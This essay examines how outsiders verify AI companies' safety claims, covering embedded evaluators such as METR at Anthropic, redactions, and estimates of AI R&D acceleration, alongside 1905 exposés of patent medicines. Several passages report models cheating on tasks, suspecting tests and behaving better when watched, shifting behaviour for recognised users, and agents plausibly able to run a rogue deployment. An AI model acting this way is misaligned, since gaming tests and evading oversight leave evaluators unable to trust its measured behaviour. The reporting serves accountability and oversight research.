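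An AI system, unlike a powder, may also change after it is analyzed. Brundage and colleagues therefore want auditors to state the assumptions behind their findings, and the findings to lapse automatically when those assumptions stop being true. They would combine occasional deep inspections with automated monitoring of the parts that change fastest.

A more fundamental difference is that a model may recognise a test, which researchers call evaluation awareness, and behave differently. In *Evaluation Awareness Scales Predictably in Open-Weights Large Language Models*, Chaudhary, Su and colleagues looked for this awareness in the internal activity of fifteen models and found that it rose steadily with model size. Chow (2026) reported in *Like US models, Chinese AI is learning to ‘game’ safety tests* that Chinese models had gone from almost no evaluation awareness to nearly the American level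 within a few months.

A test can still be valid when the model recognises it as a test. Apollo told GPT-5.5, in effect, that a high score might lead its developer to remove the ability being tested or block the model's release, and then checked whether it would deliberately do badly, which is known as sandbagging. The model still got almost every answer right. But in 52 per cent of these runs, its reasoning showed moderate or stronger signs that it suspected a test of its alignment, compared with none of the runs without the threat. A model that suspects its honesty is being tested has a reason to be honest, so the good result is less reassuring than it looks.

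A small experiment suggests that a model may cheat much less when told it is being tested. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026), Claude Fable 5.2 was given a task it could complete by cheating. It cheated in 34 per cent of runs, but in 7 per cent when told that the task was part of a benchmark measuring agents' behaviour. The same added sentence made little difference to the earlier Fable 5.1, which cheated in 57 per cent of runs without it and 53 per cent with it. The author calls the work very tentative, and the comparison used a single task. The sentence may also have worked partly as a hint to behave well. If the result holds more widely, tests that a model can recognise will make it look more honest than it is.

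Models may even respond to who is asking. Zhong, Raghunathan and colleagues, in *User Awareness in Frontier Models*, a study that Transluce published in August 2026, gave Claude 280 different user identities, mostly by changing the email address and a short note in the coding tool Claude Code. There were four groups of 70:

- well-known people in AI, with an emphasis on safety researchers
- invented people with the same employers
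- celebrities from outside AI
- ordinary Americans, as the baseline

Claude then did four kinds of task unrelated to the user. It predicted its own behaviour in ethical dilemmas, estimated its chance of solving hard problems, graded answers, and responded to requests that might be harmful. Each identity got 100 items per set-up.

The average differences were small but very unlikely to be due to chance. Claude was 1.4 percentage points less confident that it would act as it had said with well-known AI people than with ordinary users, and 1.5 points less confident of solving a problem. It also gave them grades 0.11 points lower out of ten. The shifts were much larger for some individuals. With Amanda Askell, who leads Anthropic's work on Claude's character, Claude was 5 points less confident in its own behaviour and 7.3 points less likely to treat borderline requests as suspicious. It was 14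 points more likely to be suspicious of Emily Bender. Safety researchers made up 23 of the 280 identities, but eight of the ten with the largest overall effect.

The largest of 280 effects will be partly luck, like the best of 27 leaderboard scores. To guard against this, the researchers compared Askell with four control identities on 24 models from several developers. Of these models, 22 reported lower confidence in their own behaviour with Askell than with ordinary users, and the drop was statistically significant in 16. In a full repeat on the Chinese model GLM-5.2, safety researchers also took eight of the top ten places, but Askell ranked 45th. The general pattern therefore seems more reliable than the figures for any one person.

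These results create a problem for testers, because many alignment tests use made-up names and companies, and a model may act differently for real people it recognises. Reading the model's reasoning would seldom have revealed the effect. In the main experiment, an AI judge found explicit mention of the user's identity in 118 of 14,066 trials, less than 1 per cent. Some older models mentioned it far more often (64 per cent of reasoning traces for GLM-4.6), but the newest Claude and GPT models hardly ever did, though their behaviour still shifted. None of these results show that a model was hiding something dangerous from safety researchers.

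### OpenAI's playbook and its critics

In a playbook published in May 2026, OpenAI set out what it thinks a good outside test should look like. It asks evaluators to state whether they are measuring a model's best performance, comparing models or testing safeguards, since each purpose needs a different set-up. A comparison should hold the conditions fixed, while a test of best performance should use the strongest harness a capable user could reasonably have. OpenAI also asks evaluators to report the computing budget and check for problems such as reward hacking, leaked questions and sandbagging.

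Much of this advice works against developers who want to look safe. For example, if a model was still improving when the budget ran out, it might have scored higher with more, so the company cannot fairly cite the score as proof that the model lacks a dangerous ability. Other parts are more convenient for OpenAI, which asks evaluators to run at least a baseline test of its models in Codex, its own coding tool, and warns that testers with too large a budget could overstate how likely or severe a problem is. That can be true, since a hobbyist has less computing power than a government, but someone has to decide which attackers are realistic. A company could use the same argument to dismiss a finding it disliked.

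Brundage and colleagues had argued in January that auditors should be able to choose their own measures and criteria, rather than merely confirm an approach the company has already chosen. OpenAI's playbook allows this but does not guarantee it. It does not cover the evaluator's right to publish or what happens when the evaluator and the developer disagree. It also sets aside how to test for misalignment, a model's tendency to pursue aims its developers did not intend. Evaluation awareness probably does the most damage to those tests.

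Other critics look at what developers publish themselves. Marie (2026), in *The Era of Agentic Benchmaxxing*, complained that developers release coding scores with very little information about the harness, prompts or tools. Scores published during one week in September put Meta's Muse Spark 1.3 ahead of GPT-6 and far ahead of Anthropic's Fable 5.1, but Marie did not take that ranking at face value. An outside evaluator following OpenAI's advice would have had to report most of the missing details.

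cheema (2026), in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, found a similar gap in the system card for Claude Mythos 5.2. Anthropic reported that in 43 per cent of its audit transcripts, the model internally treated the situation as a test and let this influence a real choice. The figure was 36 per cent for Claude Opus 5.5. But the card gave little or no indication of how the model's behaviour changed, or by how much. Readers therefore know that they should trust the audit less, without knowing whether to trust it slightly less or hardly at all. Anthropic did disclose the 43 per cent, which an outsider could not have measured without access to the model's internal activity.

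### Four levels of assurance

Readers of an evaluation need to know how much its authors had to take on trust. Brundage and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) for this purpose:

| Level | What the auditor sees | What a reader can conclude | Feasible now? |
|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1 | Mainly a particular system, with heavy reliance on information from the company | How that system performs, if the company's information is right | Yes, this is the best current practice |
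| AAL-2 | More non-public information, covering risks across the company | Whether the company's claims hold up, with less need to take its word | A near-term goal for the leading developers |
| AAL-3 | The full range of relevant systems and processes, with few assumptions left unchecked | More about the company as a whole, though serious deception remains possible | No |
| AAL-4 | The same range, with methods that would expose deception | That the company has not deceived the auditor about anything important | No |

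The levels measure confidence in the audit, not the safety of the company, so an AAL-2 audit of one company might find worse safeguards than an AAL-1 audit of another.

The chemists of 1905 bought their samples in ordinary shops, so no maker could prepare a special batch for them. An AI auditor can't rely on this method. To rule out deception, it would have to establish that the system it tested is the one the company uses, and that the company has not hidden a more dangerous model or an awkward record. Brundage and colleagues say that the two highest levels are not yet technically or organisationally possible, and call for research and early trials.

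Higher-level audits give auditors access to more of what companies keep secret. Depending on the audit, that could include the model's internal workings, how the company trained it, how the company uses its computing power, records of safety decisions, and interviews with staff. To protect trade secrets, the company might show some material only to a few auditors, on its own premises and under a strict confidentiality agreement. Brundage and colleagues also suggest that an AI system could summarise documents too sensitive to share. Given Epoch's experience with Sol and Fable 5, an auditor would want a way to check those summaries too.

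## Evaluators working inside an AI company

An AI company's staff can see most of the material that a thorough audit would need. On 12 September 2026, Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, proposed letting outsiders see it too. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), he argued that developers must improve their models more slowly so that work on preventing harm can keep up. Someone would have to verify such a slowdown, because a company could announce one and still keep improving models that it used only internally.

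Amodei asked every frontier developer to accept embedded evaluators, and committed Anthropic to doing so without waiting for the others. These evaluators are outsiders who work inside a developer with access close to an employee's. They would verify that the company kept its safety commitments, report incidents, and help assess both its finished models and how it trained them. *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (Gyges, 2026) quotes the passage, in which Amodei compares these evaluators with the supervisors whom regulators sometimes place among a bank's employees.

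### What Anthropic agreed to

On 15 October Anthropic announced that it had begun giving a METR team this kind of access. It had already signed a White House accord in which companies pledged to work with outside auditors or evaluators. According to Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), the company cannot publish everything that bears on safety, because some of it would help attackers and some, such as details of training and computing power, is commercially sensitive. The evaluators are to study this material and publish evidence and reasoned conclusions about the risks.

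Six METR employees can use Anthropic's internal tools and systems almost as freely as its own risk team can. They also have company hardware and a place to work, 春夏冬 (2026) reported in the Japanese news article *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限 リスク分析の公表に拒否権持たず*. Anthropic cannot veto what they publish, according to Boero (2026) in *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic*.

Krywko reports in *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?* that Amodei's September proposal reserved the company's right to redact information that was security-sensitive, legally privileged or proprietary, but ruled out redacting a finding merely because it was unfavourable. Anthropic said in its October announcement that evaluators need expertise in testing frontier models and should not own shares in the company they evaluate or depend on it financially or operationally.

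Giving up the veto was a real change. Five days after the announcement, METR published *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026), which examined how Anthropic had assessed the risk of its models pursuing aims of their own. The reviewers had started under the older terms, which allowed Anthropic to redact any part of the review or block it altogether. They state that Anthropic redacted nothing and that its comments did not change their conclusions. But they had worked only from the company's internal report, so they had much less to reveal than an evaluator with free access to the company's systems would have.

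### A claim about the speed of research

METR was already working on the harder question of how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research. In its August Risk Report, which assesses the dangers of its models, Anthropic had publicly claimed that AI had sped up its research considerably, "but not yet by a factor of 2".

METR also read a private version of the report, and *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) describes how the two versions differed. In the private version, Anthropic put its central estimate just below two and thought this was more likely to be too high than too low, but added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall".

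The number mattered because it is a threshold in Anthropic's safety framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy. The threshold is met if Anthropic observes or expects progress at twice the fastest rate it sustained before AI contributed much to the research, and AI is a plausible cause (Cotra, 2026, *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*).

METR calculated that one leading indicator in the private report implied a speed-up of 1.97 times. This was consistent with the public statement of "less than two", but METR suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative. Someone who read only the public version could easily have thought that the threshold was still far off.

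On 5 November METR published two documents about this. Its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) dealt with the August claim. METR agreed that the catastrophic risks from the models Anthropic had on 15 July were low, but thought it plausible that these models had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold. METR made its own estimate in the other document, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*.

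### How METR made its estimate

Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that METR's assessment ran from 12 August to 29 October, or about eleven weeks, with staff equivalent to about two and a half full-time people. The total effort was roughly what one person could do in half a year. Press accounts can leave the impression that METR spent anything from three weeks to three months inside Anthropic. Articles from mid-October described six people who had only just received access, which is consistent with the paper's figures because Anthropic announced the new access about nine weeks into the assessment, and the six did not all work on it full-time.

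METR's staff held about fifteen interviews and examined benchmark scores for unreleased models, measurements from training, figures on computing power and headcount, and Anthropic's forecasts for a future model. The date on which each model became available to most employees was useful because it let METR put unreleased models on the same timeline as released ones. Anthropic could turn down individual requests, though METR got more than it had expected. As usual, METR took no payment, and it used its free tokens mostly to analyse data.

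METR relied on Anthropic's records of how the unreleased models had performed and did not ask to try the models itself. An error in those records could therefore have carried over into METR's estimate.

The main measurement was Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, a score that combines results from many benchmarks. METR compared how fast the score had risen since October 2025 with its earlier rate. A ratio of two would mean that Anthropic was making as much progress in one year as it had previously made in two.

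| Basis of the estimate | Pace compared with the earlier rate |
|---|---|
| One indicator in Anthropic's private August report | 1.97 |
| The index, in METR's main analysis | 1.9 (95 per cent confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8) |
| The index, under other analysis choices | 1.1 to 2.9 |
| The index, with models from all developers included | 1.4 |
| METR's overall judgement | About 2, though 1.3 or 3 would not have surprised it |

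The confidence interval understates the real uncertainty. It accounts for error in each model's score, but not for the choice of models. METR could also have assumed a different distribution of difficulty for the benchmark tasks, and most of the alternatives fitted the data about equally well.

METR had two explanations for the lower figure of 1.4. Anthropic's earlier scores may have understated what its models could do, which would make the later rise look too steep. Or Anthropic may tune its models to benchmarks less than other developers do. A slow period at Anthropic before late 2025 could also exaggerate the change.

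The inside data helped most with a different question, whether progress had sped up or had only jumped once. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, points out that the released models alone could support a single jump, when Anthropic introduced its Mythos model. ("RSI" is recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems help to build better AI systems.) The unreleased models kept to the faster trend, and including them, which no outsider could have done, raised the estimate from about 1.7 to about 1.9.

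METR then asked how much of the acceleration came from AI. It ruled out faster growth in training compute as the explanation. One researcher said people used to skip experiments that took a day or two to set up, but now tried far more ideas with AI assistance. Another thought hiring was probably the biggest factor. METR judged that causes other than AI had probably played a large part in late 2025, but guessed that AI accounted for about 80 per cent of the acceleration by October 2026. Anthropic's staff disagreed among themselves about AI's share.

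This guess affects how one should judge the August claim. If Anthropic's models were improving at exactly twice the old rate, the increase would equal the old rate. AI accounts for 0.8 of that increase, so AI alone would have raised the pace to about 1.8 times the old rate. Anthropic could then still have said truthfully in October that AI was speeding up its research by less than a factor of two. But it might also have crossed its policy's threshold, which depends on whether overall progress has doubled and whether AI could plausibly be the reason.

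In a securities filing that week, Anthropic said it "may imminently meet" the threshold. Cotra, who works at METR but took no part in the assessment and did not see the unredacted version, concluded that Anthropic had already crossed it. Most of the METR team accepted the estimate of about two. The plausible range was 1.3 to 3, so readers cannot tell from the published evidence whether the filing or Cotra was right.

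Outsiders could at least test whether the published numbers were consistent with each other. Cotra treats capability as the product of training compute and better methods, so their growth rates add. If methods contribute growth m and compute contributes c, doubling the total growth rate while c stays the same requires methods to improve 2 + c/m times as fast. Cotra puts this multiple at 2.5 to 3, then widens the range to 2 to 3 because the size of the speed-up and AI's share of it are both uncertain.

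Better methods require researchers' labour and computing power for experiments. If the two matter equally and only labour speeds up, making methods improve 2 to 3 times as fast requires the square of that speedup in labour, or 4 to 9 times. Cotra raises the estimate to about 10 because good ideas get harder to find as researchers use up the easy ones.

In informal emoji polls, Anthropic's staff had said that the best internal model made them about 12 times faster at their own work. Cotra's calculation gave a similar figure, but it depends on several rough assumptions, and METR considered the polls very loose evidence, so the agreement may be a coincidence.

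### The evidence that Anthropic removed

Anthropic had the right to redact any non-public information from METR's assessment. METR could say where Anthropic had made redactions and whether its findings depended on the redacted material. It also published a table of the important evidence that it could and could not discuss. METR reported that it had freely shared its highest-level conclusions about risk, but that Anthropic had redacted a majority of the evidence METR found most informative. Anthropic said it aimed to remove confidential details that might help competitors speed up.

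The redactions affected some of METR's conclusions more than others. Readers can see the index scores and argue about the figure of 1.9, but the figure of 80 per cent is harder to check because Anthropic removed METR's reasons for thinking that AI now drives most of the acceleration. Anthropic also redacted the analysis of bottlenecks, meaning whatever might stop progress from speeding up further. Mowshowitz reports that METR observed no such bottleneck, which may be the most worrying finding in the assessment and is one of the hardest for an outsider to test.

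Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder responsible for its scaling policy, acknowledged that the redactions made METR's work harder to check. He argued that the details were commercially sensitive and could show other laboratories how to go faster. This argument is more serious than the usual appeal to trade secrets, because a document meant to warn about the speed of AI research would do harm if it helped competitors speed up. But the redactions also protect Anthropic's lead, and outsiders cannot tell how much each motive mattered. METR recorded the company's reason without endorsing it, and said readers had to rely on its judgement "much more than would be ideal".

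Anthropic seems to have kept Amodei's promise about unfavourable findings. METR was able to say that the company had plausibly passed a warning threshold in July and could have told readers more in its public wording. But the redactions prevented the public from repeating the reasoning, whereas the chemists who found acetanilid in the headache powders published percentages that any other chemist could check by testing a box from a shop. Mowshowitz thought the assessment was worth the redactions, but supported a proposal that Congress subpoena the company and read the full version.

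### Accenture as a paid evaluator

Besides METR, Anthropic works with SecureBio, and in October it was in early talks with several other organisations, including the AI company Hugging Face. Anthropic's largest announced arrangement is with the consulting firm Accenture, which it named on 18 September as its first embedded evaluator. Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) says that Faculty, Accenture's specialist AI business, will lead the work. Faculty's staff will attack models to find weaknesses, assess their alignment and test their safeguards.

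Anthropic and Accenture each expect to invest at least $1 billion over five years, an average of at least $200 million a year, to build capacity for this kind of evaluation. These planned totals do not show what Anthropic will pay for any particular evaluation or what share of Accenture's income will depend on the work.

Anthropic pays Accenture directly. In the same announcement, the company said that the money should come from a pooled fund or from government, and that it was paying only because neither existed yet (Stanciuc, 2026, *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator*). Accenture is also a major customer, with the largest deployment of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding tool. Anyone at Accenture who wrote a damaging report would therefore be criticising a company that pays Accenture and supplies a tool much of its staff relies on.

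This is hard to reconcile with the condition Anthropic published four weeks later, that evaluators should not depend financially or operationally on the company they evaluate. Accenture is large enough to survive without either contract, so it may not be dependent on Anthropic, but the Faculty team that does the evaluating could be. Anthropic argues that it disclosed the payment and its flaw, and that waiting for a better system would have left fewer evaluators in the meantime. It also concedes that no standards exist for what embedded evaluators should see or how they should report it, so readers have no agreed way to judge Accenture's first findings.

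### Can an evaluator with a desk stay independent?

Maurice Chiodo, a mathematician at the University of Cambridge who says he has audited around thirty AI companies, expects embedded evaluators to become lenient, because once they have a badge and a desk and enjoy the Friday drinks, they would soon be criticising people who are almost their friends. Lilian Edwards, an emeritus professor of law at Newcastle University, called the arrangement "an absolute recipe for cultural capture", which can happen without any payment.

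Chiodo also says that auditors need access to people above all, because someone who receives a million documents and has nobody to explain them can get nothing done. His two points conflict. METR's fifteen interviews gave it explanations that it could not get from the figures, but they are also the kind of contact through which evaluators and staff become friendly. A company could reduce this risk by rotating the evaluators or having a second team review their conclusions from outside, but some risk will remain as long as evaluators talk to staff.

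METR already had such contact before October. It has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works in Constellation, a shared research centre that also hosts staff from AI laboratories. Gyges argued from this disclosure that METR would probably have to step aside if held to the rules for accountants. An accountant who had lived with or dated someone at the audited company would generally have a conflict of interest.

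METR's published reviews are the best reply to the charge of capture. In May, METR (2026) reviewed an earlier Risk Report, in which Anthropic had argued that there was very little risk of a catastrophe from Claude Opus 4.6 automating research. METR found the evidence inadequate. Anthropic had relied partly on a staff survey that had too few respondents and crude answer options, and it had counted one missing answer as a "no". METR agreed that the risk was very low, but only because of other evidence, including its own tests of the model. Anthropic planned to revise its report in response, and METR published its original review alongside an updated one so readers could see what had changed.

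METR's social ties did not prevent it from reporting a counting error by the company. The November assessment was also awkward for Anthropic, which had told the public that the factor was below two. Neither document contains a softened verdict, so the evidence so far does not establish capture. But it does not rule out a gradual change, because METR did the May review and most of the November assessment before Anthropic announced the new access. A better test would be whether, over the next few years, METR's reviews of Anthropic become milder than its reviews of companies where its staff do not work on site.

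Gyges also argued that METR had too few people. Chiodo says that an audit team needs someone to match every role in the development team, because auditors cannot audit a role they do not understand. A team of six falls far short of that standard at a frontier developer. Anthropic has responded by adding other evaluators, and the METR assessment shows that a small team can still be useful if it concentrates on one question.

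The objection about power is harder to answer. Gyges wrote in September, before Anthropic published its terms, that METR has no authority over Anthropic that the company cannot revoke. The loss of the veto has since strengthened METR's position, but the comparison with banks still fails here because Anthropic lets METR in by choice, whereas a bank cannot dismiss its supervisors. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, asked more generally whether the AI industry should police itself, and observed that the company proposing the rules was winning the AI race and preparing to sell shares to the public.

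Chiodo and Edwards distrusted the right to redact from the start. Chiodo said that a company that reserves this right in its first proposal has "already lost the game in terms of safety", and Edwards expected redactions to be political and commercial rather than technical. Amodei answered with the ban on hiding unfavourable findings. The November assessment partly supports both sides, because the unfavourable conclusions remained but most of the best evidence for them was redacted on commercial grounds.

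Cotra (2026), who works at METR, made a related criticism in a personal essay in September, *Evidence about risk should be transparent*. Cotra argued that talk of "verifying" and "auditing" was premature because researchers have no settled way to measure whether a powerful system might try to escape human control. Accountants can compare a company's books with an accepted standard, but evaluators of this kind of risk have to use judgement, and other researchers cannot improve on that judgement unless they see the evidence behind it. If Cotra is right, heavy redaction also slows the development of the standards that later auditors will need.

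### What other developers allow

Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk of SpaceX both responded favourably to Amodei's proposal, according to Karpf. The outside access that METR describes at other developers has mostly been through separate projects. For its first Frontier Risk Report, METR examined the most capable internal models at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, along with private information such as how the companies used them. METR's *Progress Report* (2026) gives the main conclusion that AI agents working inside these companies plausibly had the ability and the motive to start a small "rogue deployment", a group of agents running without human knowledge. This finding was probably unwelcome to all four companies, and METR reached it months before Anthropic had any outside evaluators working inside the company.

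OpenAI has allowed other projects too. METR has tested the systems that OpenAI and Anthropic use to monitor their internal agents, and it briefly investigated how agents behaved in a hacking incident that involved OpenAI and Hugging Face. METR also names Google DeepMind, Meta and Amazon as past partners in trial risk assessments. In projects like these, an evaluator sees the company at one moment, while the continuous access that Amodei proposed would let the evaluator watch a model during training and follow the decisions about its release.

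SpaceX appears to have given outside evaluators the least access. METR acknowledges receiving access and free tokens from xAI, SpaceX's AI developer. But xAI was not one of the four companies whose internal models METR examined for the Frontier Risk Report, and none of METR's fifteen published model evaluations covers an xAI model.

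## Magazines, reporters and watchdog groups as verifiers

A reporter doesn't need a company's permission to check its claims, unlike METR's staff at Anthropic. In 1905 a magazine could pay for tests of a medicine, write to the people named in the medicine's advertising, and print what it found. Reporters and watchdog groups can check some AI claims in much the same way.

### How Collier's tested Liquozone

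Samuel Hopkins Adams drew on laboratory tests, letters to people quoted in advertisements, and reports of deaths. His November 1905 article on Liquozone, an acidified water sold as a germ killer, relied mainly on the tests and letters.

The company had advertised Liquozone as liquid oxygen, discovered by a great German chemist called Professor Pauli. Adams pointed out that liquid oxygen would freeze the drinker's throat. He traced Pauli to a Canadian named Powley, a former piano dealer who had sold the business to Liquozone's president.

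The company also claimed the support of an "overwhelming number of medical authorities", so Adams contacted many of those it named. One "doctor" in Florida was a vet. A Georgia physician had written to praise Liquozone, but his letter also said that it did not work when he took it himself, and someone had struck out that part in blue pencil. Hull House, a Chicago charity that the company listed as a constant user, had never used the product and had already protested against the claim.

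None of this settled whether Liquozone killed germs inside the body. The company's evidence was an experiment on two guinea pigs with anthrax, in which the treated animal outlived the other by several hours. Collier's arranged a larger set of tests at the Lederle Laboratories in New York, and the company's representative, a Dr Gradwohl, took part.

| Infection | Guinea pigs given Liquozone | Untreated guinea pigs |
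|---|---|---|
| Anthrax | All 12 died | All 12 died |
| Anthrax, using the company's own culture | All 4 died | All 4 died |
| Diphtheria | All 6 died | 1 of 3 died |
| Tuberculosis | All 4 developed the disease | All 4 developed the disease |

Gradwohl chose which animals would get Liquozone in the first test. Afterwards he accepted that the tests were fair and said they had proved the product totally ineffective as an internal germicide, so the company had little basis for disputing the method.

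Lederle and Adams went further, concluding that Liquozone made the animals less resistant to disease, but the evidence for this is weaker. They noted that treated animals died a little earlier, but the clearest difference was in the diphtheria test. If Liquozone had no effect and two of those nine animals were going to survive anyway, both survivors would be untreated by chance about one time in twelve.

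Before the article appeared, earlier criticism had already alarmed the lawyers on the company's board, and the company had stopped advertising for some months while they revised its claims. The new booklet dropped the liquid oxygen, the professor and the testimonials. It no longer stated that Liquozone cured any disease, but it listed the diseases "where it applies", and the list was longer than before. In response to criticism, the company had removed the statements that anyone could prove false but kept the implied promise of a cure.

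Adams named 23 people who, according to newspapers, had died between October 1903 and August 1905 after taking headache remedies containing acetanilid. One was Mary Bispels, an 18-year-old in Philadelphia, who took two Orangeine powders, following the printed directions, and died within three hours. The coroner blamed kidney and heart disease, aggravated by acetanilid poisoning. Cases like this showed that the powders could kill, but not how often, because Adams did not know how many people took them safely. He also blamed the powders for much of the recent rise in deaths from heart failure, but he did not compare people who took them with people who did not.

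### The wrong analysis of Dr Pierce's medicine

Edward Bok, the editor of the Ladies' Home Journal, started earlier than Adams; his magazine stopped accepting patent-medicine advertisements in 1892. Bok liked evidence that readers could understand at a glance, as he recalls in *Cleaning Up the Patent-Medicine and Other Evils*, a chapter of his 1920 autobiography. When an advertisement invited women to write to Lydia Pinkham "in her laboratory" 22 years after her death, he printed it beside a photograph of her gravestone. The makers of Mrs Winslow's Soothing Syrup denied that it contained morphine, so Bok bought a bottle in London, where the law required the label to disclose it, and published a picture.

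In May 1904 Bok published a list of 27 medicines and their contents. He wrote that Dr Pierce's Favorite Prescription, a remedy for women's ailments, contained alcohol, opium and digitalis, a heart drug, but it contained none of the three. Bok had taken the analysis from the secretary of the Massachusetts State Board of Health, who had taken it from a German chemist. Bok was reassured to find it in nearly all the standard reference works, but they may have copied it from each other. The American Medical Association's chemists avoided this risk by buying the medicines and doing their own analyses.

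R. V. Pierce's company sued the magazine's owner, the Curtis Publishing Company, for $200,000. Two months after the article, the magazine printed a retraction. According to *A Vindication for Dr. Pierce*, a newspaper item that reads like a paid notice, the retraction said new analyses had found no alcohol, opium or digitalis. The jury awarded $16,000 and costs. Pierce put the final payment of $17,581 in the title of a pamphlet, *Judgment obtained against Ladies' home journal by Dr. R.V. Pierce*.

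Bok thought the award was so small because the public had turned against patent medicines. He may have been right, but the award was far more than the one cent that the makers of Wine of Cardui later won from the American Medical Association. The Association had called Cardui a fraud, which was partly a matter of judgement, whereas Bok had made a statement about ingredients that any chemist could disprove.

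The error also gave Pierce an advertisement. In a 1906 newspaper notice, *Verdict for Dr. Pierce Against the Ladies' Home Journal*, the company complained that hundreds of thousands of people had read the accusation under large black headings but never saw the retraction in small type. The complaint was reasonable, but the verdict concerned what was in the bottle, and a reader could easily take it as proof that the medicine worked. At the trial, the company's vice-president had defended the claims of cure by citing his professional experience and the many thousands of women who had recovered.

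Tracing testimonials had risks. The makers of Peruna sued Curtis after the magazine called a congressman's testimonial fraudulent and printed his denial. The makers said they had two original letters from him, according to the newspaper report *Big Publisher Sued*. Adams was more careful with a similar case. Admiral Schley had written a letter that most readers would take to mean Peruna had forged his endorsement. Adams examined the signed original of the endorsement and reported that it seemed genuine.

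An honest mistake like Bok's would probably cost a publisher less today. Barbas (2021), in *The Press and Libel Before New York Times v. Sullivan*, explains that the Supreme Court later required public officials suing for libel to prove that a statement was false and that the publisher acted with "actual malice", meaning it knew the statement was false or recklessly ignored that possibility. In 1967, in a case against Curtis, the Court extended protection to criticism of public figures. A leading AI developer would probably count as a public figure.

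### Did the exposés move Congress?

The usual account is that public anger produced the Pure Food and Drugs Act of 1906. The U.S. Capitol Visitor Center's *The Pure Food and Drug Act* credits *The Jungle*, Upton Sinclair's novel about the Chicago meat industry. Law and Libecap connect the novel more directly with a separate meat inspection law, and credit Adams's articles with much of the public demand to regulate medicines.

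Law and Libecap tested the effect of the exposés by comparing two Senate votes. In March 1903, 32 per cent of the senators in the study voted to consider a bill very similar to the later Act. In February 1906, four months after Adams's series began, 71 per cent supported the bill that became the Act. Law and Libecap estimated how the interests in each senator's home state affected the vote, allowing for party and ideology. If the exposés mattered, the medicine makers should have lost influence between the votes and reformers should have gained it. They measured reformers' strength mainly by the dues paid to the Women's Christian Temperance Union, which objected to the alcohol in medicines.

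A positive number in the table means senators were more likely to vote yes where that interest was stronger. The standard error, in brackets, measures the uncertainty of each estimate. An estimate at least about twice its standard error is unlikely to be due to chance.

| Interest in the senator's state | 1903 | 1906 |
|---|---|---|
| Patent-medicine production per head | −0.73 (0.31) | −0.20 (0.22) |
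| Temperance Union dues | 1.30 (0.95) | 3.87 (1.34) |
| Makers of straight whiskey | 2.23 (0.62) | 1.94 (0.71) |
| Physicians per 1,000 people | 0.14 (0.39) | 0.63 (0.37) |

The medicine makers' opposition was detectable only in the 1903 vote, and the reformers' support only in the 1906 vote. Business interests still mattered. Makers of straight whiskey wanted a law that would put cheaper blended whiskey at a disadvantage, and their presence in a state raised the chance of a yes vote by about 40 percentage points in both votes. Doctors, who competed with patent medicines, also seem to have helped in 1906, though that estimate is less certain.

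Law and Libecap conclude that rival businesses had blocked one another's bills for years, and that the exposés ended the deadlock by making it risky to oppose reform. Harvey Wiley, whose Bureau of Chemistry would enforce the new law, also had something to gain. He supplied campaigners with analyses of medicines and worked closely with Adams as Adams gathered material.

The votes alone are weaker evidence than they appear in the table. The estimate for medicine makers changed by 0.53, but if the two votes are treated as independent, the standard error of that change is about 0.38. For Temperance Union dues the change was 2.57, with a standard error of about 1.6. Either change could be due to chance. Republicans also became more likely to vote yes, which Law and Libecap attribute to pressure from President Theodore Roosevelt. Two votes are too few to separate his effect from that of the magazines.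 But women's groups and other consumers sent Congress many petitions about patent medicines after Adams's articles. The exposés probably helped the law to pass when it did, though nobody can say by how much.

### Leaks and whistleblowers

Reporters usually need an insider to check how an AI company behaves. In May 2024 the news site Vox revealed that OpenAI's exit agreements threatened departing staff with the loss of their equity. Sam Altman, the chief executive, said he had not known about the provision. Vox then published leaked company documents that bore his signature and gave OpenAI broad power to take equity back. His signature does not prove that he had read every clause, but readers could check his statement against the documents instead of relying on an anonymous former employee's account.

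Some whistleblowers give a warning instead of documents. Jacob Coxon left Anthropic in September 2026 and wrote that the people building AI "earnestly believe that it could kill us all by the end of the decade". In *Well, That Sounds Bad*, Johnson (2026) reports that Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment research at Anthropic, agreed with the warning. Hubinger put the chance that AI would kill everyone within ten years at more than 10 per cent. His agreement supports Coxon's account of what some insiders believe, but it does not show outsiders whether that belief is correct.

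In *AI 'Whistleblower' Said He Had No Outside Help. Then the Receipts Dropped*, an article on the conservative site RedState, Smith (2026) alleged that a public relations firm had been involved, though Coxon had denied having outside help. If the allegation is true, people have reason to trust Coxon less, but Hubinger's estimate does not depend on Coxon's honesty.

The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought* notes that SB 53, California's law on frontier developers, protects whistleblowers. The law covers employees whose job is to assess or manage serious safety risks and who report a danger to the state attorney general, federal authorities or someone responsible inside the company. It does not cover giving documents to a reporter, so an employee who did what Vox's sources did would still be taking a legal risk.

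### Watchdogs that read the companies' documents

The Midas Project, a watchdog group that Tyler Johnston founded, tracks whether AI companies keep their public commitments. In February 2026 it accused OpenAI of breaking its own safety framework by releasing GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model. Nolan (2026) reported the dispute for Fortune in *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law*.

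Altman had said the model was OpenAI's first to reach the "high" category for cybersecurity risk. At that level, OpenAI's framework required extra safeguards against a model that deceives people, sabotages safety research or hides its abilities. The Midas Project said OpenAI did not appear to have put those safeguards in place. SB 53 requires large developers to follow the frameworks they publish, so omitting the safeguards could have broken the law.

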